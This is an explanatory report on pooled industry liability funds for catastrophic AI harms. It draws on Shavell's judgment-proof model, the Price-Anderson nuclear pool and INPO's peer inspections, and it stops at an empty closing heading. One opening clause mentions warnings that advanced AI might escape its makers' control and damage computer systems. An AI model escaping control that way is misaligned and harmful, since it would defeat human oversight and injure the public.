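# Pooled industry funds for catastrophic AI harms and their effect on safety incentives

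## What a pooled fund does, and why it can raise or lower care

In a pooled fund, the firms in an industry collectively pay for harm that any one of them causes, through levies in advance or charges afterward. Nuclear operators, oil companies, vaccine makers, banks and owners of fuel tanks all belong to such funds. Legal scholars have proposed similar ones for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

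The proposals start from a mismatch between the harm a developer could do and the money it has. Outside experts and the industry itself warn that advanced AI systems might help terrorists make biological weapons, set off a financial collapse, or escape their makers' control and damage computer systems. For scale, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists past losses of about $10 billion worldwide from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, tens of billions from the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, and about $16 trillion in the United States alone from the coronavirus pandemic. No company could pay $16 trillion. If one developer caused even a fraction of that loss, most victims would not be fully compensated, and the developer would have had too little reason to prevent the harm.

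### Liability as an incentive

Liability law encourages care by making firms pay for accidents. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes without proof of fault. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how these incentives change when the firm cannot pay in full.

In the model a firm chooses its safety spending, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. An accident does harm L. The total cost to society is therefore

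x + p(x) · L

and spending is at its best level when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. But a firm with assets A cannot lose more than A. If it cares only about its expected costs, it minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means the smaller of the two. If A is at least as large as L, the firm's sum and society's are the same. If A is smaller, the firm stops spending too early. Such a firm is judgment-proof: it is unable to pay the full damages it could owe, and so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. That unpaid part is the residual liability.

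A developer with $100 billion might cause an accident that does $400 billion of harm. A safety measure that cuts the chance of that accident by one percentage point would prevent $4 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $1 billion, so the developer would turn it down if it cost $2 billion.

The total effect depends on how quickly spending reduces risk, which nobody knows for AI. For illustration, suppose the chance of an accident is p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/2), where x is safety spending in billions of dollars. The chance is then 10% with no spending, and each additional $1.4 billion halves it. Society would want the developer to spend $6.0 billion, which lowers the chance to 0.5%, but the developer will spend $3.2 billion, which leaves it four times as high, at 2%.

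The same gap affects whether a company takes the risk at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because it counts only the $100 million it could lose. On the curve above, the developer expects safety and accidents to cost it $5.2 billion, which is $3.2 billion of safety spending plus a 2% chance of losing $100 billion. It would therefore go ahead with a project worth $7 billion, even though the full cost of safety and accidents is $11.2 billion and the project would leave society poorer.

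Once the damages from a disaster would bankrupt a developer, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get, even if the possible harm grows from $400 billion to $4 trillion. An essay in the magazine Noema makes this point about an AI disaster that kills a million people.

A negligence rule does somewhat better in the model because a firm that takes the required care escapes liability, rather than just becoming less likely to face it. Shavell proved that firms begin to comply while their assets are still below the harm they could cause. On the same curve, they begin to comply at about $147 billion in assets. A developer with $100 billion still finds it cheaper to take less than the required care and risk losing everything it has.

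Real firms may take more or less care than the simple model predicts. The owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets, so the effective A is larger than the balance sheet shows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses at length a model that Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric built around this effect. In their model, a firm that mainly fears ruin from an accident may take even more care than is best for society, while a firm that mainly fears ruin from poor profits takes less care than the simple model predicts. A start-up burning through its investors' money looks more like the second.

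Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also asked which AI companies a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one company. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would have survived it, but several smaller developers probably would not. Trout concluded that the race for market share distorts safety decisions more than judgment-proofness does. That may well be right at $20 billion, but it does not apply to a $400 billion harm, which would match or exceed the net assets of most companies.

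Shavell showed why a firm in this position often will not buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 could owe $100,000 and buys full cover, seven-tenths of the premium goes toward losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the developer with $100 billion, the share is three-quarters. A firm that looks only at expected cost will buy no cover, so a fund for catastrophic harm usually needs a law that requires firms to join, or a bargain that makes joining worthwhile.

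### Moral hazard and free-riding

Moral hazard is the fall in a party's care when someone else will bear part of the cost of its accidents. Insurance is the textbook cause, but a firm that expects a government rescue has the same reason to take less care, and so does a judgment-proof firm, whose victims bear the part it cannot pay. Moral hazard therefore exists even without a pooled fund. The developer was already leaving three-quarters of the harm out of its calculation, and a badly designed fund can lead it to leave out the remaining quarter as well.

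Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions, safety work or monitoring without doing one's share. A free-riding firm neglects work that would benefit others, whereas under moral hazard a firm neglects risks whose costs fall on others.

In the simplest case, a developer free-rides by staying out of a voluntary fund. It saves the levy and still benefits if prompt payments to victims keep the public and the legislature from turning against the whole industry. Compulsory membership prevents this, provided members cannot reduce their levies by under-reporting whatever the levy is based on.

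AI companies are tempted to free-ride on each other's safety work because the findings spread. As Trout describes it, each company bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors get much of the benefit. Companies also share a reputation. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and later at Chernobyl set back nuclear power as a whole, including operators who had done nothing wrong. A comparable AI accident would hurt every developer, so each one benefits when the others are careful and would rather they paid for the safety work.

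The same problem can weaken monitoring even inside a compulsory fund. A member that bears a fifth of the pool's losses gets a fifth of the savings from any inspection, but pays the whole cost if it does the inspecting. Left to themselves, members will therefore inspect one another too little. A common inspectorate that all members must fund avoids this problem.

### Two aims, and the terms that serve them

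A fund can aim to compensate victims, prevent harm, or both. Shavell treated compensation as a separate problem, with remedies that include compulsory insurance for potential victims and a publicly financed fund. He suggested that if compulsory liability insurance would make firms careless, it might be better for potential victims to carry more insurance. A penalty can also deter harm without compensating victims, since a $100 billion fine paid to the treasury would deter the developer exactly as much as $100 billion in damages.

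How well a fund serves each aim depends on its terms, especially the retained loss, which is the amount the firm that caused the harm must pay itself before or alongside the pool. If members pay a flat levy regardless of how careful they are, a developer that takes more care can reduce only its retained loss and its share of any later charge on all members. The retained loss replaces A in the developer's calculation, so if it is smaller than the firm's assets, the firm takes less care than it would with no fund. If the firm must pay out everything it has before the pool pays anything, it takes as much care as it would under liability alone, and the pool pays victims the rest of what they are owed.

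To raise care above that level, a fund needs risk-rated contributions, which rise and fall with each member's estimated risk. If a developer's contribution equals the pool's expected payout on its behalf, every percentage point it takes off the chance of an accident saves it the full $4 billion, so it will spend as much on safety as society would want. The table applies the earlier curve to a developer with $100 billion and an accident that does $400 billion of harm, assuming the fund can always pay.

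| Arrangement | Developer's stake | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund, strict liability | $100bn | $3.2bn | 2% | $100bn |
| No fund, liability capped at $20bn | $20bn | none | 10% | $20bn |
| Flat levy, no retained loss | none | none | 10% | $400bn |
| Flat levy, retained loss of $50bn | $50bn | $1.8bn | 4% | $400bn |
| Flat levy, retained loss of $100bn | $100bn | $3.2bn | 2% | $400bn |
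| Accurate risk-rated contributions | $400bn | $6.0bn | 0.5% | $400bn |

The zeros are artefacts of the curve, since real developers have other reasons to avoid disasters. All four funds in the table compensate victims equally well, but an accident is twenty times as likely under the worst fund as under the best.

The last row depends on someone being able to see how careful the developer is. Shavell's result for compulsory full insurance is that firms take the efficient amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they cannot. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, likewise found that insurance requirements improve care where insurers can observe it and dilute it where they cannot. Insurers can easily verify physical equipment but not the quality of staff training, and much of AI safety work is closer to training. As Trout points out,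 however, a premium that is too high or too low on average can still encourage care, so long as it changes by the right amount when the firm becomes safer or riskier.

The timing of payments also matters. Money that a fund collects in advance is available to victims even if the industry has since collapsed. A retrospective premium, which members owe only after an accident, leaves the money in their businesses until then. But victims then depend on the surviving firms' solvency, and a catastrophe that ruined one AI developer could easily frighten investors away from the rest. The prospect of such a charge does give members a reason to worry about one another's conduct, which a flat levy, once paid, does not. If advance payments are risk-rated, they also turn a remote disaster into a cost in this year's accounts. Managers who hold their posts for a few years and answer for quarterly earnings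 may otherwise never be affected by it.

A fund may also have recourse, the right to recover what it paid from the firm responsible. It can then compensate victims at once and collect from the firm later. Full recourse affects care in much the same way as a retained loss equal to the firm's assets. Ordinary insurers get a similar effect by refusing claims from grossly negligent clients, but a fund for victims cannot sensibly do that, since the victims would go unpaid. Recourse recovers nothing from a firm with no assets left, and if the rules allow it only against deliberate or reckless conduct, firms repay nothing for harm caused by ordinary carelessness.

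A liability cap is a legal limit on what a firm or an industry must pay for one accident. Legislators grant caps when they want firms to stay in a business or want a risk to be insurable. Capping a firm's liability below its assets has the same effect on care as reducing its assets to the level of the cap, as the $20 billion row of the table shows. A cap on the industry's total liability may leave the responsible firm's incentive to take care unchanged and only reduce what victims receive.

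Monitoring can be done by government inspectors, a commercial insurer, or a mutual insurer, which the insured firms themselves own. The members can also do it directly through peer monitoring, in which firms that would share the cost of one another's accidents inspect and pressure each other. Shavell's remarks on a related remedy, making third parties liable for a firm's accidents, suggest when peer monitoring will work. That remedy reduces risk to the degree that the third parties have assets at stake and can control what the firm does. Rival AI developers could meet the first condition, but control is harder because an inspection that would expose a weak safeguard might also expose a trade secret.

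### Whether insurers reduce harm

Scholars of insurance law have long disagreed about whether insurers do this observing and pricing well enough to improve safety. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that they often do, and sometimes better than governments. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut its premiums and win customers. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the savings from each accident avoided. A condensed version for the Cato Institute describes pollution insurers who send engineers to examine how landfills are built, and car insurers who give discounts, often of 20%, for a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. The transmitter also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so an insurer of many owners will pay for that wider benefit even though no single owner would. Their best evidence comes from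 workplace injuries, where premiums based on each employer's accident record appear to have improved safety, especially at larger firms.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued the opposite in 2022, saying that most of what insurers do only restores care that the insurance itself had removed. Such critics, in Trout's summary, cite failures such as insurers underpricing risk to gain market share and helping clients hide information. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, find the same pattern in cyber insurance. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical detail, and set most premiums by a client's revenue or sector, so better security did little to lower a client's premium. Many avoided closer checks for fear of losing customers to laxer competitors. Trout replies that cyber insurers have since begun to scan clients'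 systems continuously, and that insurance can reduce harm where firms' incentives were too weak to begin with. The two positions are partly compatible. If a firm could pay for all the harm it might do and behaved accordingly, insurance could hardly improve its care. Insurance can make a judgment-proof firm more careful, but only if the insurer can see what the firm is doing and set its premium accordingly. The competition that kept cyber insurers' checks light would matter less in a compulsory pool, because a developer that disliked the inspections could not take its business elsewhere.

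## Nuclear accidents: the Price-Anderson pool in the United States

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended several times, requires owners of American nuclear power reactors to belong to a pool of this kind. When an accident at one plant does more damage than the plant's insurance covers, every owner owes an equal charge for each of its reactors. No accident has yet been large enough to trigger the charge, so the evidence on how the pool affects safety comes mainly from its rules and from a few estimates of what its liability cap is worth.

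### Why the industry needed a law

In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Nobody knew how likely a serious accident was, and in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst one could cause $7 billion of property damage. No insurer would take on such a risk alone, so insurers formed pools, in which each company declared how much it was willing to lose and the pool sold cover up to the total. The most they could offer was $60 million. Electric utilities and reactor manufacturers did not want to risk bankruptcy by being liable for the rest.

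The Act closed part of the gap with public money. Each operator had to buy the $60 million of insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more (Faure and Vanden Borre, *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, 2008). The law capped liability at the combined $560 million, less than a tenth of Brookhaven's worst case. Congress expected the young industry to need this help for about ten years.

By 1975 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought the industry could pay for accidents itself. That year's amendments introduced a retrospective premium, under which the owner of each licensed reactor would owe up to $5 million if an accident exhausted the insurance. As new reactors opened, their owners' commitments to pay replaced the government's. By 1982 the owners would pay up to $400 million and the insurers $160 million, so victims could still count on only $560 million, but none of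 it came from taxpayers. Each additional reactor then raised the total. Congress increased the charges sharply in 1988, bringing the total to about $7 billion, and again in 2005, bringing it to $10.8 billion.

### The layers today

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, gives the current terms in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, which only American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies, sells. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. If the damage exceeds $500 million, each reactor's owner owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors in the pool, this second layer can raise about $15 billion.

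If that is still too little, a 5% surcharge raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the two layers then provide a total of about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing more. Congress has committed to considering further relief, but the Act includes no source of funding for it.

The formula for the charge is in a model insurance policy that the Code of Federal Regulations reproduces as *§ 140.109 Appendix I*:

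reactor's charge = excess loss × (reactor's maximum charge ÷ sum of all reactors' maximum charges)

Since every reactor now has the same maximum, each reactor's share is the excess loss divided by 95. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million, which leaves $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The law limits instalments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so owners would pay that amount for each reactor for four years and the last $1.2 million in the fifth.

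The table shows who would pay for accidents of three sizes if the company responsible owned only one reactor.

| Damage | Insurers | Owner responsible | Owners of the other 94 reactors | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4bn | $0.4bn | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $10bn | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | $9.4bn | nothing |
| $90bn | $0.5bn | $0.17bn | $15.6bn | $73.7bn |

It is unclear how fast victims would receive this money. Faure and Vanden Borre expected the NRC to advance it and collect from the owners later. The Congressional Research Service warns that the annual limit of about $2.3 billion for the whole industry could slow payments. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must also approve a plan that prioritizes the claims.

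The money also depends on the owners' solvency. When Faure and Vanden Borre wrote, the NRC did not examine in any depth whether each owner could pay. American Nuclear Insurers made owners sign a bond and asked limited liability companies for a guarantee from a parent company. If an owner still defaulted, the insurers would pay only a small sum. Under the 1977 policy in the federal rules, they would have covered the unpaid charges on six reactors. By 2008 the maximum charge per reactor had grown almost twentyfold, and the insurers' $30 million would have covered less than a third of one reactor's charge. A major accident could also cut the owners' income when the charges came due. Japan, for example, had shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

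The smallest reactors have terms much like those of 1957. A reactor of less than 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and owes no retrospective premium, and the government covers the remaining damage up to $560 million. Slightly larger reactors get a discount because several at one plant can count as a single reactor. The owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors, for example, could owe $165.9 million in retrospective premiums rather than $995.6 million.

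### What a careless owner pays

The second layer charges careful and careless owners the same amount per reactor. In 2008 Entergy ran eleven reactors and Ameren ran one. If Ameren's reactor had caused a disaster, Entergy would have paid eleven times as much as Ameren into this layer. Faure and Vanden Borre consider the per-reactor charge a limited form of risk rating, since a company with more reactors creates more risk. But an owner cannot lower its charge by running a reactor more safely.

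The pool also has few ways to recover what it pays out. The model policy lets the insurers take over the insured owner's claims against others, but this gives them no claim against the owner. The same cover protects companies that designed, built or supplied the plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a single law firm represented the operator, the designer and the builder.

A safety upgrade that cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 10,000 would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year. The other reactor owners would save $940,000 of that, the insurers $50,000, and the company that paid for the upgrade $10,000, if it had only one reactor. Even if the insurers passed on their whole saving through a lower premium, the company would gain only six cents for each dollar of harm to the public that it prevented. Under ordinary strict liability, a company with $5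 billion to lose would gain fifty cents.

American Nuclear Insurers does make some effort to price safety. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers inspect plants and use what they find to set premiums and recommend improvements. The insurer told Faure and Vanden Borre that it scored each reactor in twelve areas, and that the score could lower a premium by 20% or raise it by 30%. At the 2025 average premium, the best and worst scores would lead to premiums about $550,000 a year apart. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in more than that in a day. The insurer is also a monopolist, and research on other insurance markets has found that monopolists adjust their prices to risk less than competing insurers do.

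The owner's main financial reason to prevent a serious accident is probably that it would destroy the reactor, an asset worth billions of dollars, and end the income from it. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up each site, but an owner could easily lose far more than its policies pay. A mutual insurer owned by the operators provides this coverage. If the accident in the example cost the owner $3 billion in uninsured losses at the site, the upgrade would save it another $300,000 a year on average, thirty times its saving on the pool's charges. An AI developer might lack this incentive, since a catastrophe that its model caused elsewhere could leave its data centers unharmed.

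The Supreme Court relied on a similar argument when it upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas had argued that the cap, then $560 million, unfairly took away their right to full compensation. A federal trial court agreed, and also found that the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that an assured fund, plus Congress's promise to act if the fund ran out, was a fair substitute for lawsuits that might have bankrupted the utility and left victims with less. It also reasoned that the cap would not encourage carelessness, because it did not weaken the licensing process and a major accident could still ruin the utility.

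In Regulation (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes accepted that an accident would cost the operator a great deal even with the cap, but noted that this loss would be far below the $100 billion of damage possible in the worst case. He thought the cap therefore left the NRC responsible for preventing carelessness, and he doubted that regulators could do it. His evidence came from a Canadian lawsuit over a similar cap, in which another economist, Ralph Winter, testified that regulation left the utility Ontario Hydro some discretion and that an internal memo showed it looking for alternatives to spending more on safety. This testimony supports the theory that caps weaken safety incentives, but it does not establish that they have caused accidents. Heyes found little or no hard evidence either way.

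At nuclear sites that contractors run for the Department of Energy, the government encourages care through penalties rather than liability. It pays for any damage to the public up to $16.6 billion, so the contractor owes victims nothing, but the department can fine contractors for safety violations. Employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal charges. These penalties can apply even if no accident has happened and the contractor could not afford to compensate victims of one.

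Faure and Vanden Borre also saw the shared charge as a reason for owners to monitor one another. In the example, the other owners would together save $940,000 a year if the careless company installed the upgrade, but an owner with one reactor would save only $10,000, hardly enough to pay for an inspection. Reactor owners began sharing the cost of inspections after the Three Mile Island accident.

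The equal charge has a practical advantage. The Swedish economist Göran Skogh argued that companies can agree to share losses even when nobody can estimate the odds of an accident, whereas an insurer needs some estimate to set a premium. But companies will agree to equal shares more easily if they believe they pose similar risks, and an unusually careful company would have reason to object.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

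The pool's insurers faced their largest set of claims after Three Mile Island, where one reactor's core partly melted. They had $140 million of cover for the plant. The NRC says money was already available when Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families advances for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. That is roughly half of the $151 million that the American Nuclear Society says the nuclear insurance pools paid for all claims in the Act's first 43 years.

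This is good evidence that the first layer can pay quickly after a modest accident. The second layer has never paid out, because no American accident has done more damage to the public than the first layer could cover.

The Fukushima disaster gives a better sense of what a catastrophe would cost. Three reactors released radioactive material, and the Japanese government had to intervene financially. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion, over five times what the American pool could raise for an accident at one reactor. The Service calculates that the limit for an accident involving three reactors would be higher, at $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of charges. That would cover little more than half of the damage from Fukushima.

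Residents near American plants cannot easily insure themselves against the shortfall. All property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents because the Act covers them. The market or the law would have to change before potential victims could carry more insurance, as Shavell suggests they might.

Whether victims get more from the pool than they would under ordinary liability depends on the plant owner's other assets. If the owner's only valuable asset was the ruined reactor, nearly all the compensation would come from the pool. But suppose a utility with one reactor and $20 billion in other assets caused a $90 billion accident. It could lose all $20 billion under ordinary strict liability. Under the Act, victims would get $16.3 billion from the insurers and the industry, slightly less than the utility's assets might have provided. The utility would owe $166 million,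 less than 1% of its other assets, so the Act would remove almost all of its financial responsibility for harm outside the plant.

### How much the cap is worth

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because without it owners would have to insure against larger accidents or risk paying for them. Heyes and Liston-Heyes explain in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) that the cap can cause harm in two ways. It makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, which may lead companies to build too many reactors. It also weakens an owner's reasons to prevent an accident and to stop one from getting worse.

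Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy from two numbers: the premium insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They assumed a general shape for the curve relating the size of accidents to their probability, and chose the version that best fitted both numbers. They then used the curve to calculate the average yearly damage above the liability cap and what it would cost to insure. They estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments.

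Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment under the same title, showed that these figures were four to ten times too high. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents with total damage below $160 million. In fact they paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large. If q is the damage in millions of dollars and f(q) is its probability density per reactor-year, the corrected condition is

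∫₁¹⁶⁰ q · f(q) dq + 160 × P(q > 160) = 0.28

where 0.28 is the insurers' expected payout, $280,000 a year. Dubin and Rothwell had left out the second term, so they needed more frequent or more expensive accidents to account for the same premium. With the correction, the subsidy fell to about $13.3 million per reactor-year before the amendments and $2.3 million after them.

Even the corrected figures are weak evidence, because they depend heavily on the assumed probability of a severe accident. The calculation used an NRC estimate that a reactor had 8 chances in 10 million each year of causing more than $10 billion of damage. At that rate, a $90 billion accident would add $59,000 a year to the expected damage above today's cap. Heyes and Liston-Heyes got a much larger number, presumably because their curve allowed for accidents far more expensive than Fukushima. But the world's reactors have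 had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If American reactors were equally dangerous, the expected damage above the cap would be about $7.4 million per reactor-year, more than a hundred times the $59,000 figure. American reactors may well be safer, and two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate.

In *Regulation*, Heyes called both sets of estimates, including his own, unreliable at best. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and has set the premium to match. Heyes said that nobody does, and that the true subsidy could be ten times his estimate.

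The industry's behavior suggests it values the cap highly. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without renewal "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants." His claim is hard to reconcile with a subsidy of $2 million or $3 million a year for a plant that costs billions to build. Heyes thought the industry's lobbyists must believe the subsidy is large. Investors may also refuse to accept a small chance of losing the whole company. If so, an estimate of average damage would understate how much the cap affects their decisions.

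### The international comparison and the 2024 extension

Faure and Vanden Borre partly defended the American system by comparing it with the international conventions that many European countries follow. Those conventions also cap the operator's liability, but governments pay much of the compensation above the cap. In 2008 the main European scheme provided less than $500 million in total. They calculated that a $7 billion accident in France would have left about $6.4 billion unpaid, whereas American owners would have had to pay the full $7 billion. Governments had agreed in 2004 to raise the European total to €1.5 billion, including €800 million of public money, but the change took effect only in 2022. In *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy*, Faure and Fiore (2009) also judged the American system far less distorting.

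The defense is strong on compensation, because the American pool promises victims many times more and charges it to the industry that creates the risk. Making nuclear power bear more of its accident costs also lets it compete more fairly with other sources of electricity. The defense is weaker on whether the pool makes owners more careful. An owner deciding whether to pay for an upgrade has no more reason to consider damage that other owners will cover than damage that taxpayers will cover, unless the other owners can make that owner behave differently. Faure and Vanden Borre themselves left open whether the pool was large enough and whether its charges reflected risk closely enough.

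They also praised the American law for adapting to new circumstances, which the conventions had been slow to do. Congress had revised it about once a decade, and several of the revisions had made the industry pay more. Before the Act's next expiry, in 2025, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) prepared the NRC's required report to Congress, *The Price-Anderson Act*. Christopher Hanson (2021), then the commission's chairman, wrote in his covering letter that the report recommended "only modest changes" because the Act provided for prompt and fair settlement of claims.

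In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The maximum charge will still rise with inflation every five years, but Congress no longer has to reconsider every decade or two whether the pool is large enough or whether operators of safer reactors should pay less.

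## Nuclear operators inspecting one another after Three Mile Island

Since 1979 the owners of American reactors have inspected one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they fund and govern. INPO is the best evidence that firms will monitor each other if they share the cost of accidents. Its inspections are demanding, and the industry's safety record improved after they began. But the owners had several reasons to want inspections, and shared liability was probably one of the weaker ones.

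### How the inspections work

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. Nuclear plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, in December 1979. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, another federal commission considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how it worked in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011).

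INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. About a third of the team are permanent inspectors. Another third are on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest work for other plant owners and join for a single visit. The team examines operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watches crews handle simulated emergencies. The plant must then explain how it will fix each problem.

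Owners pay for INPO according to how many reactors they have. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. No owner has to pay for an inspection alone, and the shared funding lets INPO match the industry's salaries, which government agencies often cannot do.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. When the commission wrote, about 40% of plants had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the owners' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. Any chief executive whose plant got a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1.

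INPO does not publish the grades, and it removes the plant's name when it circulates lessons from an inspection. It does notify the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. Secrecy probably makes employees and executives more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are right. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that INPO inspected some plants too gently and that an organization funded by the industry has a conflict of interest.

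### The link to insurance

The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer that covers its members' own accident losses, such as plant damage, decontamination and lost power production. It reviews INPO's grades at least once a year and charges less for plants with good ones. A member that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight. No member has tried, and according to *Changing Business as Usual*, NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the insurance of one that did.

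This condition makes INPO membership less voluntary than it looks. The NRC requires owners to insure their sites, and AM Best (2025), a credit rating agency, reports that NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. An owner that wanted to free-ride by leaving INPO would therefore have trouble keeping its plant insured.

NEIL's members also share one another's losses. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member a retrospective premium of up to ten times its annual premium. A member that pays $3 million a year could owe another $30 million. NEIL has never charged a retrospective premium, but it requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral so that they can pay one.

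The maximum charge is a multiple of the annual premium, so it depends partly on a plant's risk, unlike the equal charges under the Price-Anderson Act. A plant that improves its grade lowers both its annual premium and the most it could owe after someone else's accident. The weakness of NEIL's pricing is that it reflects damage to members' property rather than harm to the public, although the two often occur together.

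### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two operating reactors, became a symbol of INPO's power. The Deepwater Horizon commission said that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant in 1987 and that INPO's criticism led to several top executives losing their jobs. Documents from the time support the claim about the executives better than the claim about the closure.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the events at Peach Bottom in a January 1988 letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. The company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and warned the company's chief executive. A year later, INPO gave the plant a 5. According to the commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept operating. INPO inspected the plant again in October 1986 and improved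 its grade to 4.

On March 24, 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the shutdown a week later. Pate wrote that the reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers went to the NRC after they failed to get the company's managers to fix the problem. By then, more than two years had passed since INPO's first warning.

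INPO had correctly identified low standards and weak supervision but had not discovered how bad they were. In interviews for the company's internal investigation, witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights. They also described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. In December 1987 the company refused to show INPO the interview records until Pate insisted.

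The insurance link did not prevent any of this. In 1984, at NEIL's request, Philadelphia Electric had told INPO to send the insurer every evaluation of its reactors, so NEIL should have known about the 5. Pate's chronology includes no action by NEIL, and if NEIL raised the company's premium, the increase was not enough to change how the company ran the plant.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It assembled a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's directors that the underlying problems began at headquarters and that the recovery plan would not solve them. In his January letter he wrote that no one at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable, and he asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. In April 1988 the company submitted a more thorough plan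 with new managers, which the NRC attributed to "considerable prodding" by itself and other outside organizations.

The two reactors reopened in May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. While the plant was running, the company could survive INPO's criticism without changing much. After the NRC closed it, the company was losing money every month and needed the NRC's permission to restart, so it had a much stronger reason to listen.

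### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the top of its reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that corroded the steel. The cavity measured four inches by five and was six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only the vessel's stainless steel liner remained at that spot.

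NRC inspectors found that evidence of corrosion had existed since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to notice it. Boric acid and corrosion particles had been clogging filters elsewhere in the plant. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's findings, FirstEnergy, the NRC and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other reactors.

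Spreading such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. On its normal schedule it would have evaluated Davis-Besse about twice between 1998 and 2002, so either its teams missed the problem or their findings did not lead the owner to fix it. The NRC missed the corrosion too, so the case shows that two sets of inspectors can fail together, not that peers are worse inspectors than governments. There had been only two earlier cases of this type of corrosion, both in 1987, and inspectors who learn mainly from past accidents may be slow to recognize an unusual problem.

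### What the safety record shows

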